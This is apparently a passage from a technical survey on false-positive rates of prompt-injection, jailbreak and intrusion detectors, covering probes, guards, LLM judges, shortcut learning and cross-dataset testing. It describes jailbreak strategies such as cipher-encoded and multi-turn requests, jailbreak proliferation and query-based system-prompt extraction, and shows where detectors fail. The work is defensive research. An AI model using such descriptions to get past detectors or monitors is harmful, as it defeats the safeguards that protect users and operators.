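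Training on anomalies that looked very different from the normal class did less harm. When Ye and colleagues used sneakers instead of shirts, detection rates for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags rose to 80% or higher, and the rates for other clothing stayed fairly stable. Mixing shirts and sneakers improved detection of most classes, but trousers became harder to detect in all three mixtures. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in the scores, which affect unseen anomalies unevenly. This is a problem for attack detection because the attacks that builders most want to add often resemble harmless traffic.

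A biased sample of attacks can also raise the FPR. Their results don't show this because they held the FPR constant by choosing the threshold from normal data, but they point out that the same analysis works with a fixed detection rate and a varying FPR. In the Gaussian example, suppose biased training moves the scores of an unseen attack from N(3,1) to N(2,1). If an operator then lowers the threshold until the detector again catches 75% of those attacks, the FPR rises from 1% to 9.2%.

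Changing the benign examples has a more direct effect on the FPR. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Across six models, standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection and 92% to 98% of harmless passages formatted like injections. When the training data also included harmless cases that matched the attacks, these rates fell to 4–27% and 3–16%, respectively, at the default threshold.

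Part of that improvement probably came from where the default threshold fell. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on normal traffic instead, the probe trained with the extra benign examples caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the probe trained without them. A builder with normal traffic but no matched examples could therefore have kept most of the detections by moving the threshold. The large figures also come from applications in the probes' training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and how the researchers set the threshold.

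*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which training with harmless prompts that contain injection-like wording reduced false alarms on other prompts from the same collection from 6 in 113 to none. The mean F1 rose from 0.038 to 0.451. The sample is too small to establish a low FPR, because a detector with a true FPR of 2.6% would still flag none of 113 prompts about one time in twenty.

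### Rapid Response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) observes that attackers often break new defences within hours. It proposes that developers monitor for successful jailbreaks and use a handful of examples to block the whole class of jailbreak.

Their benchmark covers six jailbreaking strategies, such as writing a harmful request in a cipher or leading a model towards a forbidden subject over several turns. For each strategy, the researchers give the defence a few successful attacks, then test it on new attacks of the same kind and on an unseen variant. For example, a defence given requests in the Caesar cipher is also tested on requests in Morse code.

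A few examples are too few to train most detectors, so the researchers used "jailbreak proliferation". They asked a language model to summarize the strategy behind an observed attack and write new attacks that applied it to other harmful requests, aiming for 1,000 per strategy. Five defences then used the results:

| Defence | Use of the attacks | Use of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes a text pattern for each attack | The system rejects any pattern that matches a known benign prompt |
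| Guard Fine-tuning | An existing guard, Llama Guard 2, receives further training on the attacks | Half of the training examples are benign |
| Embedding | A simple classifier learns from the attacks' embeddings | The classifier also learns from 6,000 benign prompts, each with five times the weight of an attack |
| Guard Few-shot | The guard sees the five stored attacks most similar to the new input | The examples shown to the guard include no benign prompts |
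| Defense Prompt | A language model writes text to add to the user's prompt that stops the attack | The system checks that the model still answers a benign prompt |

Guard Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Much of this reduction came from proliferation. Without it, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of generated attacks.

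None of the five defences was trained only on attacks. Guard Few-shot adds only attacks, but it adds them to a guard already trained to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones. The regex defence resembles a traditional signature detector, but it also uses benign prompts to help remove patterns that are too broad.

That check can miss false positives that add up across patterns, because the defence flags an input if any pattern matches. Suppose it has 5,000 patterns, and each matches a different 1 in 100,000 benign prompts. Together they would flag 5% of benign traffic, yet each pattern would have about a 94% chance of passing a check against 6,000 benign prompts. Because the system discards the patterns that fail, the remaining patterns flag none of those 6,000 prompts, so only new benign prompts can reveal the problem.

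Peng and colleagues measured refusals on benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences increased the refusal rate by an amount the researchers considered acceptable, and Guard Fine-tuning increased it the least. The researchers had set its threshold so that the system would refuse the same share of prompts as before the extra training. This choice partly explains the small increase, but successful attacks also fell, which shows that the guard had become better at separating attacks from these prompts.

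The refusal figures are weaker evidence about other users because the defences also used WildChat prompts as benign examples. The researchers acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen WildChat before and that the extra training may have partly fitted it to that dataset. WildChat's creators had also filtered the prompts for inappropriate content. This may have removed harmless questions about violence, drugs or sex, which a guard is more likely to flag.

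Later work used benign data closer to deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested guards for one of Anthropic's Claude models on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the company's chat service. The guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. This is much better evidence about that service than a result from a public dataset, but the conversations may not represent those in other products.

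*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that jailbreaks evolved fairly slowly, which allows a detector to adapt as they change. It predicted that such adaptation would work poorly if an entirely new technique appeared suddenly, and proposed adding active monitoring to catch such cases.

The researchers also found attacks in their supposedly benign data. They generated a response to each WildChat prompt, used an automated tool to find toxic responses, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts that had produced them. Of these, 54 were jailbreaks, and relabelling them left 19,650 benign prompts. If the 54 had stayed in the benign set, a detector that correctly flagged all of them would have appeared to have an FPR of at least 0.27%. Even a detector that made no errors would therefore have appeared to miss a 0.1% FPR target.

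### Leaving out one family of attacks

Researchers often test whether a detector can handle new attacks by training it on all but one attack family, testing it on the missing one, and repeating this for each family. This is a good test of generalization to new attacks, and much stricter than a random split in which every family appears in training. However, it can produce an FPR of zero that is a poor predictor of the FPR on new benign traffic.

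*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model. An attacker may spread an extraction attempt over many innocent-looking queries, so AdvGuard checks each query separately and also looks for relationships between queries. For the second check, it builds a graph that links similar queries in a session, and a statistical test picks out unusually large or tightly connected groups. A neural network then classifies each group as an attack or not, based on the links within it.

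The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn. AdvGuard detected an average of 99.98% of the graphs from the missing family, with an FPR of 0% every time. They had randomly split a single pool of benign prompts into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, with no prompt in more than one part. Only the attacks were new, so all four tests measured the FPR on benign prompts similar to those used in training.

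Each test had only about 1,000 benign graphs, so zero false alarms would be compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.3%, even if the graphs were an independent random sample of the traffic AdvGuard would process.

Nayan and colleagues also found that AdvGuard's FPR changed with the benign traffic. When they mixed all four attack families with three collections of harmless conversations, the FPR was 0.10% on OASST1, 1.19% on ChatAlpaca and 3.40% on WildChat. They also tested only the component that checks each query separately, and its FPR varied much more. It flagged at most 1.2% of the queries in each of five benign sets, but 11.5% in OASST1 and 18.3% in WildChat.

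The 0% figure also comes from classifying whole graphs in the leave-one-family-out test, while the other experiments count individual queries. Neither rate fully measures how false alarms affect users. AdvGuard blocks the rest of a session once its neural network classifies a group of queries as an attack, so one false alarm can stop many legitimate requests.

Small differences between the published rates deserve little weight. Prompt-Guard-2, which the researchers ran for comparison, scores each query separately, so attacks elsewhere in the traffic can't affect its FPR. Yet its reported FPR on a set of mathematics problems was 10.75% in the test with one attack and 4.15% in the test with another, so the sample of problems or some other part of the set-up must have differed. AdvGuard's FPR, unlike Prompt-Guard-2's, could depend on the attacks, because earlier queries in a session affect how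 it treats later ones.

Researchers could test both kinds of shift by leaving a benign collection out of training along with each attack family. For example, they could train AdvGuard without PLeak attacks or WildChat conversations, then measure its detection rate on the attacks and its FPR on the conversations.

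## When attacks and benign examples come from different datasets

Public collections of prompts often contain only one class. For example, AdvBench consists entirely of harmful requests, and the Enron corpus consists of ordinary company emails. A builder who needs both classes may combine several such collections, and a learning algorithm can then get nearly perfect results by telling the collections apart.

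### A toy case

Suppose a builder has 5,000 prompt injections and 5,000 benign examples. The injections all come from a collection of tool outputs in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The benign examples are all chat messages. The rule "flag anything in JSON" catches every attack and flags no benign example. Even on a random fifth of the data set aside for testing, the rule has a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%, because the test examples come from the same two collections.

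The builder then connects the detector to an agent. JSON from the agent's tools makes up 30% of its benign traffic, so the FPR rises to 30%. The detector also misses every injection that arrives in a chat message.

The JSON format is a source shortcut because it identifies the dataset an example came from, not whether the example is an attack. A better rule, such as flagging tool outputs that contain instructions for the model, might also score perfectly on this data, so the data don't favor it over the shortcut. Adding more examples from the same two datasets, however many, wouldn't change this.

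A third dataset can expose a rule that flags all JSON as attacks. If the builder tests the rule on 1,000 harmless JSON outputs, it flags all of them. If the builder adds them to the training data instead, the rule gets only 10,000 of 11,000 examples right, and the algorithm can do better by using a different rule. But real datasets also differ in length, spelling, topic and layout, so the detector may learn another shortcut.

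### Simulated attacks on a simulated network

Axelsson couldn't check his suspicion about the background traffic in the DARPA tests, but Mahoney and Chan (2003) examined the 1999 data in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. Lincoln Laboratory had simulated the background traffic because real traffic contains private emails and passwords. Mahoney and Chan believe the laboratory generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines, even where both had the same network address.

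This affected the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter in each packet's header that every router lowers by one. Seven unrelated attacks had TTL values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training traffic. The simulated background traffic used only 9 of the 256 possible values. Mahoney and Chan counted 177 on a real university server, where an unfamiliar TTL would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

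To show how easily a detector could exploit such traces, they built one that "could not possibly work". It read one byte of each packet that opened an incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that didn't appear in training. The best version read the third byte of the sender's address and detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

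Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with equal amounts of real traffic from the university server, in both training and testing.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Third byte of the sender's address | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| First byte of the TCP window size | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
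| First byte of the destination port | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

The address version stopped raising alarms, presumably because every value of that byte appeared in the real traffic it trained on. The other three still raised alarms, and far more of them were false. Unrealistic background data can therefore inflate the detection rate, hide false alarms, or both. None of these detectors had trained on attacks, so they had not learned to associate a source with a label, but the difference between the sources still made their test results look good.

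In the simulation, only two attacks opened mail connections without a standard greeting, so a rule that flagged missing greetings would have had an FPR of 0%. On the real server, the same rule would have flagged about 3% of mail requests, because the mail protocol doesn't require the greeting.

The problem also affected LERAD, a detector Mahoney and Chan had built earlier that learns its own rules from attack-free traffic. At 100 false alarms, it detected 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in the mixed data. They judged that 56% of the detections in the simulated data and 83% of those in the mixed data depended on a feature related to the attack, though they called their criteria somewhat subjective.

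Mixing data can also introduce a new shortcut. All the real packets were addressed to one university server that didn't exist in the simulation, so a detector could have modelled the two kinds of traffic separately. Mahoney and Chan prevented this for one of the detectors they tested by replacing the server's address with that of one of the four simulated targets, chosen at random.

Researchers have found similar faults in newer data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four models trained on traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The models separated malicious from benign flows almost entirely by whether the TTL was 63 or lower. Nearly all the machines behind the benign traffic had the same TTL, so most of the models' errors were false positives on harmless flows with a different one. The researchers collected the data again from a more varied set of machines. In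 *SoK* (2022), a small decision tree trained on CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6% using the source port and each flow's start time. The start time may reveal when the researchers ran an attack, but it can't help classify traffic recorded later.

One way to check for shortcuts is to train the same detector with and without the suspect fields. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this to test how much detection depends on host identities and timestamps. The method works for network flows because each field has a name. Prompts have no named fields, so researchers usually have to leave out whole datasets instead.

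### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include prompt injections, jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content and attempts to extract hidden information, so a harmful request counts as an attack even if it contains no injection. After Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password-protection prompt, 17 remained, of which six contained only attacks, five only benign prompts and six both.

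The detectors were linear probes that applied logistic regression to a language model's activations. Fomin tested them with five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset can appear in both training and testing. LODO testing holds out each dataset in turn, trains a new probe on the others, and tests it on the held-out dataset.

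With the model Llama-3.1-8B and the same threshold throughout, LODO gave these results for the purely benign datasets:

| Held-out dataset | Content | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| Enron | Company emails | 10,000 | 17.4% |

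When the training data included Enron emails, the probe flagged only 0.8% of 4,000 other Enron emails. The two Enron figures come from different samples, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. At these rates, a company that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would get 80 false alarms instead of 1,740.

The makeup of the training data may explain this. The attack dataset LLMail consists of about 10,000 injections written as emails. BIPIA is 95% attacks, and many of its injections are hidden in emails. Without Enron, the training data may therefore have contained many more malicious emails than harmless ones, as in the JSON example. Fomin didn't test this explanation separately.

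A developer who can train on emails from the company that will use the detector may get an FPR closer to 0.8%. The 17.4% figure is a more useful warning for a developer whose customers' emails are unavailable. Enron was only one company, so neither figure is a forecast of the FPR elsewhere.

The range from 0.4% to 17.4% is also too wide to be explained by sampling error, which is only about 0.4 percentage points for the Enron figure. The rate on a sixth benign source could fall anywhere in that range or outside it, and testing more prompts from the first five sources would do little to help predict it.

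Fomin also held out all five benign datasets together, which left roughly 15,000 benign prompts from the mixed datasets for training. The average FPR rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. (The paper also gives starting averages of 6.5% and 6.8%, but 5.8% is the correct one for this comparison.) Part of the increase may come from duplicates. Of all prompts, 10.5% had exact copies in another dataset, and all of these were benign prompts shared among the benign-only datasets. A probe tested on one of these datasets could therefore have been trained on some of the same prompts from another, which would make the ordinary LODO figures somewhat too low.

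Indirect injections reach the model through outside material such as emails or documents. Raising the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the FPR from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also cut detection of these attacks from 66.7% to 53.1%. At an FPR of 0.4%, the probe detected only 20.5% of them.

### The gap between the two tests

On both classes together, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B, and LODO gave 0.912. The gap appeared in all four models for which Fomin ran both tests:

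| Model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models looked almost equally good in cross-validation alone, but their results on individual datasets varied much more. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool outputs, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

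The pooled AUC in LODO combines scores from 17 different probes. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own test dataset well. A deployed detector has only one set of scores, so part of the measured gap may not carry over to it. The Enron comparison doesn't have this weakness, because it counts the emails that score above a threshold.

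Shortcuts are easiest to learn when a dataset contains only one class, but single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap between cross-validation and LODO accuracy. In five datasets that contained both attacks and benign prompts, LODO accuracy was on average 12.5 percentage points lower. That average leaves out BIPIA, which is so heavily weighted towards attacks that including it raises the figure to 41.1 points. Large benign datasets such as Dolly, on which the probes did well in both tests, made the overall gap look smaller.

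### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time when its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Accuracy was 89.1% with raw activations, and guessing would give about 6%. The activations therefore contain easily accessible information about a prompt's source, which attack detectors could use as a shortcut, but this result alone doesn't show that they did.

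A second analysis looked at the detectors themselves. In a linear probe, each feature has a coefficient that sets how strongly it raises or lowers the score. Let w be a feature's coefficient when the probe trains on everything, and w₋ᵢ its coefficient when dataset i is left out. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i.

A feature with a coefficient of 4 in the full probe and 1 without Enron has a retention of at most 0.25, so much of its weight depends on Enron. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 with Gemma-3-27B. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

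Six of the 14 would be hard to find by comparing attacks with benign prompts, because they are active much more often on attacks. One of them looked useful in that comparison but kept only 3% of its weight when a single mixed dataset was left out.

If these features caused the gap, removing them should have improved the results on held-out datasets. Removing all 14 instead lowered the average AUC by 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features take their place when these are removed. That would fit the shortcut explanation, since datasets differ in many ways, but the experiment can't confirm it.

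Fomin also tried seven remedies, six of them on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train a network to hide the dataset's identity from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each example by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight each example by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
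| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to eliminating the gap. Because the changes are in accuracy, we can't tell from them whether any remedy reduced false alarms but made the detector miss more attacks.

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no overall effect, so the loss on InjecAgent was specific to the original 16. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to help the probe detect attacks as well. JSON may be an example, because an order to the model is more suspicious in a tool output than in a user's own message. A detector that can no longer recognise JSON may lose this clue along with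 the shortcut.

A builder can instead choose the training datasets more carefully. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) tried to predict which dataset would be best to add to a probe's training data. Similarity between ordinary activations was almost useless. They also tested a measure based on how the activations change when the same question precedes every prompt, and it picked the best dataset 94.7% of the time. The method can only choose among existing datasets, so it can't help if nobody has collected harmless emails.

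LODO results also depend on which datasets the tester includes. If several share a method of construction, the held-out one will be more familiar to the detector than real traffic would be. If they are unlike the traffic the detector will receive, the result could be too high or too low. Fomin acknowledges that LODO doesn't measure resistance to attackers who study a detector and adapt to evade it.

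### Detectors that somebody else trained

Fomin also ran several ready-made detectors on the same benchmark. Their builders had trained them on other data, so this was not strictly a held-out test, but it is similar to the situation of a user who downloads a detector.

Deepset's prompt-injection detector caught more than 99.9% of indirect injections but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught only 8.0% of indirect injections. Biswas had measured a far higher false-positive rate for ProtectAI-v2 on emails and tables, using a different threshold.

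At an equal FPR, the better detector depended on how low that FPR was. At an FPR of 3.0%, Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. At an FPR of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 caught 37.3%. Fomin writes in the summary that probes lead these products on indirect attacks at matched FPRs, but that isn't true for Prompt-Guard-2.

Another option is to ask a general language model whether a prompt is safe. Fomin tried four ways of asking Llama-3.1-8B, on about 10,000 prompts from three datasets of indirect injections and three benign ones:

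| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections detected | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request to classify the prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| A request that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| The role of a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The model and the test data stayed the same, so the instructions alone changed the detection rate more than eightfold. The judge gives a verdict without a score, so its operator can't adjust a threshold and has to find better wording for the instructions instead.

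The "security analyst" version had an FPR of 40.6% on OpenOrca and 91.1% on benign emails from BIPIA, the same kind of document that contains BIPIA's attacks. A judge that flags nine out of ten clean emails would also flag most injected ones, even if the injections had no effect on its verdicts. Its detection rate on emails therefore means very little, even to a user who cares mainly about catching attacks.

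### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Probes do even worse when their training data come from only two datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from benign instructions. The benign examples came from the Alpaca dataset, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new examples from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98% for all seven language models they tested.

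They then tested the probes on Dolly. Probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 4.8% to 11.0% of it, depending on the language model, and those trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 12.4% to 20.8%. The benign training data were the same, so the choice of attacks can change the FPR on new benign traffic. The BeaverTailsEval probes also detected more harmful requests in new datasets, so part of the difference in FPR may come from where the thresholds fell.

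Detection of unfamiliar attacks was poor with both. On AdvBench, the probes caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of harmful requests. Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly and caught 90.8% of AdvBench when each was held out of training. Fomin's much wider range of training datasets may well explain some of the improvement, though the two projects also used different attacks and classifiers.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of requests from four datasets while keeping each request's grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes with either Alpaca or Dolly as the benign class and tested them on the harmless versions. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

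The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests from two of the datasets, which kept them harmless but changed the form of the sentences. False alarms fell to between 0% and 17.3%, which is strong evidence that the probes were reacting largely to how the requests were written. The probes also reacted to alarming words in harmless questions, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program.

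A much simpler classifier, which only counted words and short phrases, reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on examples from its own training datasets. This shows that a classifier could pass the test without understanding a request, though it doesn't prove that the probes used the same clues.

The rates of 63% to 92% would rarely apply to a whole service, because few users write requests that copy the form of a harmful-request dataset so closely. Some of the replacements are also odd, which might affect a probe's output. The rates of 4.8% to 20.8% on Dolly better indicate what could happen with ordinary instructions, though they come from only one dataset.

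Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of Alpaca prompts and none of the Dolly prompts, and they recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use that ability. The test used the original datasets, so it doesn't show how the models would have classified the cleaned requests.

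### Matched pairs

A dataset builder can prevent many source shortcuts by using the same text in both classes. The builder pairs each benign example, such as an email or a tool output, with a copy that has an attack inserted. Both versions have the same source, topic and format, so a detector can't use these to tell which one contains the attack.

In the JSON example, the builder could take 1,000 harmless tool outputs and 1,000 harmless chat messages and make an attacked copy of each. The rule "flag anything in JSON" would then catch 1,000 of the 2,000 attacks and flag 1,000 of the 2,000 benign examples. Its detection rate and FPR would both be 50%, which is no better than guessing. Any rule that depends only on the carrier must make the same decision about an original and its attacked copy, so its detection rate always equals its FPR. If a detector's two rates differ, it must be responding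 to the inserted text.

Pairs are useful even if the builder only tests with them. If a judge flagged 93% of injected emails and 91% of the same emails without the injections, the paired test would show that the injections barely affect its decisions. A test that took its benign examples from Dolly might miss this.

Inserting attacks into clean text can also create shortcuts. In the BIPIA examples that Fomin used, the attack always comes at the end of the text, so a detector could learn to look for an abrupt change of subject in the last sentence. Attacked copies are also longer than the originals. Varying the attack's position helps, and the builder can insert a harmless sentence of similar length into some of the clean copies. If that sentence is also an instruction, such as a request to reply by Friday, the detector can't succeed by flagging every instruction. Kale and Vishwanath used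 a similar idea when they matched their harmless training cases to the attacks.

Both members of a pair should also go into the same split, either training or test. If the clean copy of an email is in the training set and the attacked copy is in the test set, a detector that has memorised the email as benign may miss the attack. If the copies are reversed, the detector may raise a false alarm on the clean one.

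Some attacks have no carrier. If a user simply asks for bomb-making instructions, removing the attack would leave an empty prompt. For such attacks, the cleaned requests in *False Sense of Security* are about as close as one can get to matched pairs, but each cleaned request necessarily differs from the original in subject as well as in harm.

The FPR measured on the clean half of a matched set applies only to carriers like those in the set. If they are all Enron emails, the detector may flag a far larger share of another company's benign emails. The builder therefore has to keep both members of every pair from at least one source of carriers out of training.

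## Intrusion detectors tested on another network's benign traffic

Several groups have trained an intrusion detector on one network's traffic and tested it on another's. Most report that performance drops sharply, but they often summarize the drop as accuracy or F1, which can hide whether the detector missed attacks or raised false alarms.

### Why normal traffic differs between networks

An office network may carry web browsing and video calls during the day and large backups at night. On a factory network, sensors may send the same short message to a controller every few seconds. A detector trained on the factory's traffic could mistake an office backup for data theft.

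Apruzzese and colleagues describe a flow record as the product of what the two machines did, the network they did it on, and the software that recorded it. Suppose a user downloads the same file over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, on two networks. If one network uses port 22 for SSH and the other uses port 4022, the two records will differ. The recording software may also measure duration in seconds on one network and in milliseconds on the other.

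These choices can greatly change the number of flows in a dataset. One version of the public dataset CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has 3.1 million flows, while another, which different researchers made with different software, has 8.3 million. A change of recording software could therefore change a detector's FPR even if the network stayed the same.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as spam filtering and product recommendation but was rarely used in deployed intrusion detectors. They argued that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new, as an anomaly detector must. Such a detector can only work if its model of normal behaviour is nearly complete.

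Network traffic makes this difficult because of what Sommer and Paxson called its "immense variability". The mix of applications, connection lengths and bandwidth use can change greatly within hours, even on one network. Errors also do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even when a detector correctly reports unusual traffic, the analyst still has to work out whether it was an attack. Sommer and Paxson didn't rule out machine learning for intrusion detection, but they advised researchers to look for a narrow set of attacks and to understand why their detectors work.

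Apruzzese and colleagues accept that every network is unique but argue that attacks behave much the same way everywhere. For example, a machine infected with botnet software regularly contacts the server that controls it, whatever else is happening on the network. A supervised detector can learn this pattern from labelled attacks, so it doesn't need a complete description of normal traffic.

This is a good reason to expect some detection to carry over to a new network, but a weaker reason to expect a low FPR, because harmless programs also contact servers regularly to check for updates or new mail. The number of such programs varies by network.

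*NetSentry* (Liu and Patras, 2022) follows the advice to keep the target narrow by looking for automated activity early in an attack, such as port scanning or password guessing. Because a single connection may look benign, the detector examines sequences of up to ten flows between the same two machines. It performed much better on an unfamiliar dataset than most of the alternatives tested, but its false-positive rate still rose sharply.

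### Borrowed attacks and local benign traffic

Apruzzese and colleagues based their testing framework, XeNIDS, on their view that attacks transfer better than benign traffic. It takes benign flows from one network and attacks from others. They used six datasets and reduced each flow to 12 features, such as duration, bytes in each direction and whether each address was inside the network. For each kind of attack, they trained a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

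Most of these detectors did poorly on attacks from other networks, and adding those attacks to the training data greatly improved detection. Testing a fixed detector on new attacks can't change its false-positive rate, because the benign traffic is the same, but retraining the detector can. Apruzzese and colleagues rightly say that builders should check for this.

Their printed formula for the FPR, however, divides the number of false alarms by the number of attacks instead of the number of benign flows. This may be a misprint, but if they used this formula, a true FPR of 1% would appear as 9% on a dataset with nine benign flows for each attack.

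Detection may also have improved partly because the benign flows and the added attacks came from different networks, so the detectors could use differences between the networks to spot attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues remove some obvious clues, such as exact addresses and port numbers, and warn that high detection rates can give a "false sense" of security.

Their tests also assume that the system sends each flow to the most suitable detector. With unlabelled traffic, an operator might have to run every detector, and the false alarms could add up.

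### Changing the whole dataset

Layeghy and Portmann changed both the attacks and the benign traffic. They used four datasets with the same 43 features, sampled a million flows from each, and trained four supervised models on each dataset. They then ran each trained model on the other three datasets without further training.

Because F1 depends on the share of attacks, the table compares their F1 scores with that of a useless detector that flags everything.

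| Test dataset | Share of attacks | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 of models trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.04% to 94.8% |
| ToN-IoT | 64.0% | 78.0% | 0% to 85.5% |
| CIC-2018 | 12.0% | 21.3% | 4.5% to 57.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 4.0% | 7.7% | 0% to 9.6% |

An F1 near zero means that the model found almost no attacks, but its FPR could be anything. Other values are harder to interpret. For example, three models trained on BoT-IoT had an F1 of 22.3% on CIC-2018, and a model with that score could have caught every attack while flagging about 94% of benign traffic, or caught only 13% of attacks with no false alarms. On BoT-IoT, a model that caught every attack would lose only 0.2 points of F1 if it also flagged every benign flow.

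Layeghy and Portmann emphasise that swapping the training and test datasets can greatly change the result. An Extra Tree model, which resembles a random forest, had an F1 of 94.8% when they trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% when they swapped the datasets. Part of that difference may be unrelated to what the model learned, because a detector that flags everything would show a similar gap.

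They also conclude that models trained only on benign traffic generalize better overall than supervised ones. But they tested the benign-only models on versions of the datasets with equal numbers of attack and benign flows, and the supervised models on the original proportions. Flagging every flow in a balanced dataset gives an F1 of 66.7%. One of the benign-only models scored between 54.7% and 76.3% on the datasets it was trained on, so it had little performance to lose on other datasets.

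Marco Cantone and colleagues (2024) ran another cross-dataset study with four classifiers and several related enterprise datasets. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) reports that the study's results fell from nearly perfect to about chance, a drop Cantone and colleagues attributed to anomalies in particular datasets. A detector performing at chance flags about the same share of attacks as of benign traffic, but that share could be 1% or 99%.

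### Industrial devices

Hakim and colleagues studied small models that could run on industrial equipment. They trained a decision tree and three neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, which contains traffic from a test installation of connected devices. They tested the models on Gotham, a dataset from 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a dataset from an industrial control system.

On new examples from Edge-IIoTset, all four models caught about 95% of attacks. Hakim and colleagues don't report the FPR, but it can be recovered from the precision p, the detection rate D and the share of attacks b by rearranging the formula for precision:

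FPR = D × (1 − p)/p × b/(1 − b).

The FPR on Edge-IIoTset was about 0.7%. On the other datasets, with their original proportions of attacks, the same calculation gives:

| Model | Gotham: attacks detected | Gotham: FPR | WUSTL: attacks detected | WUSTL: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
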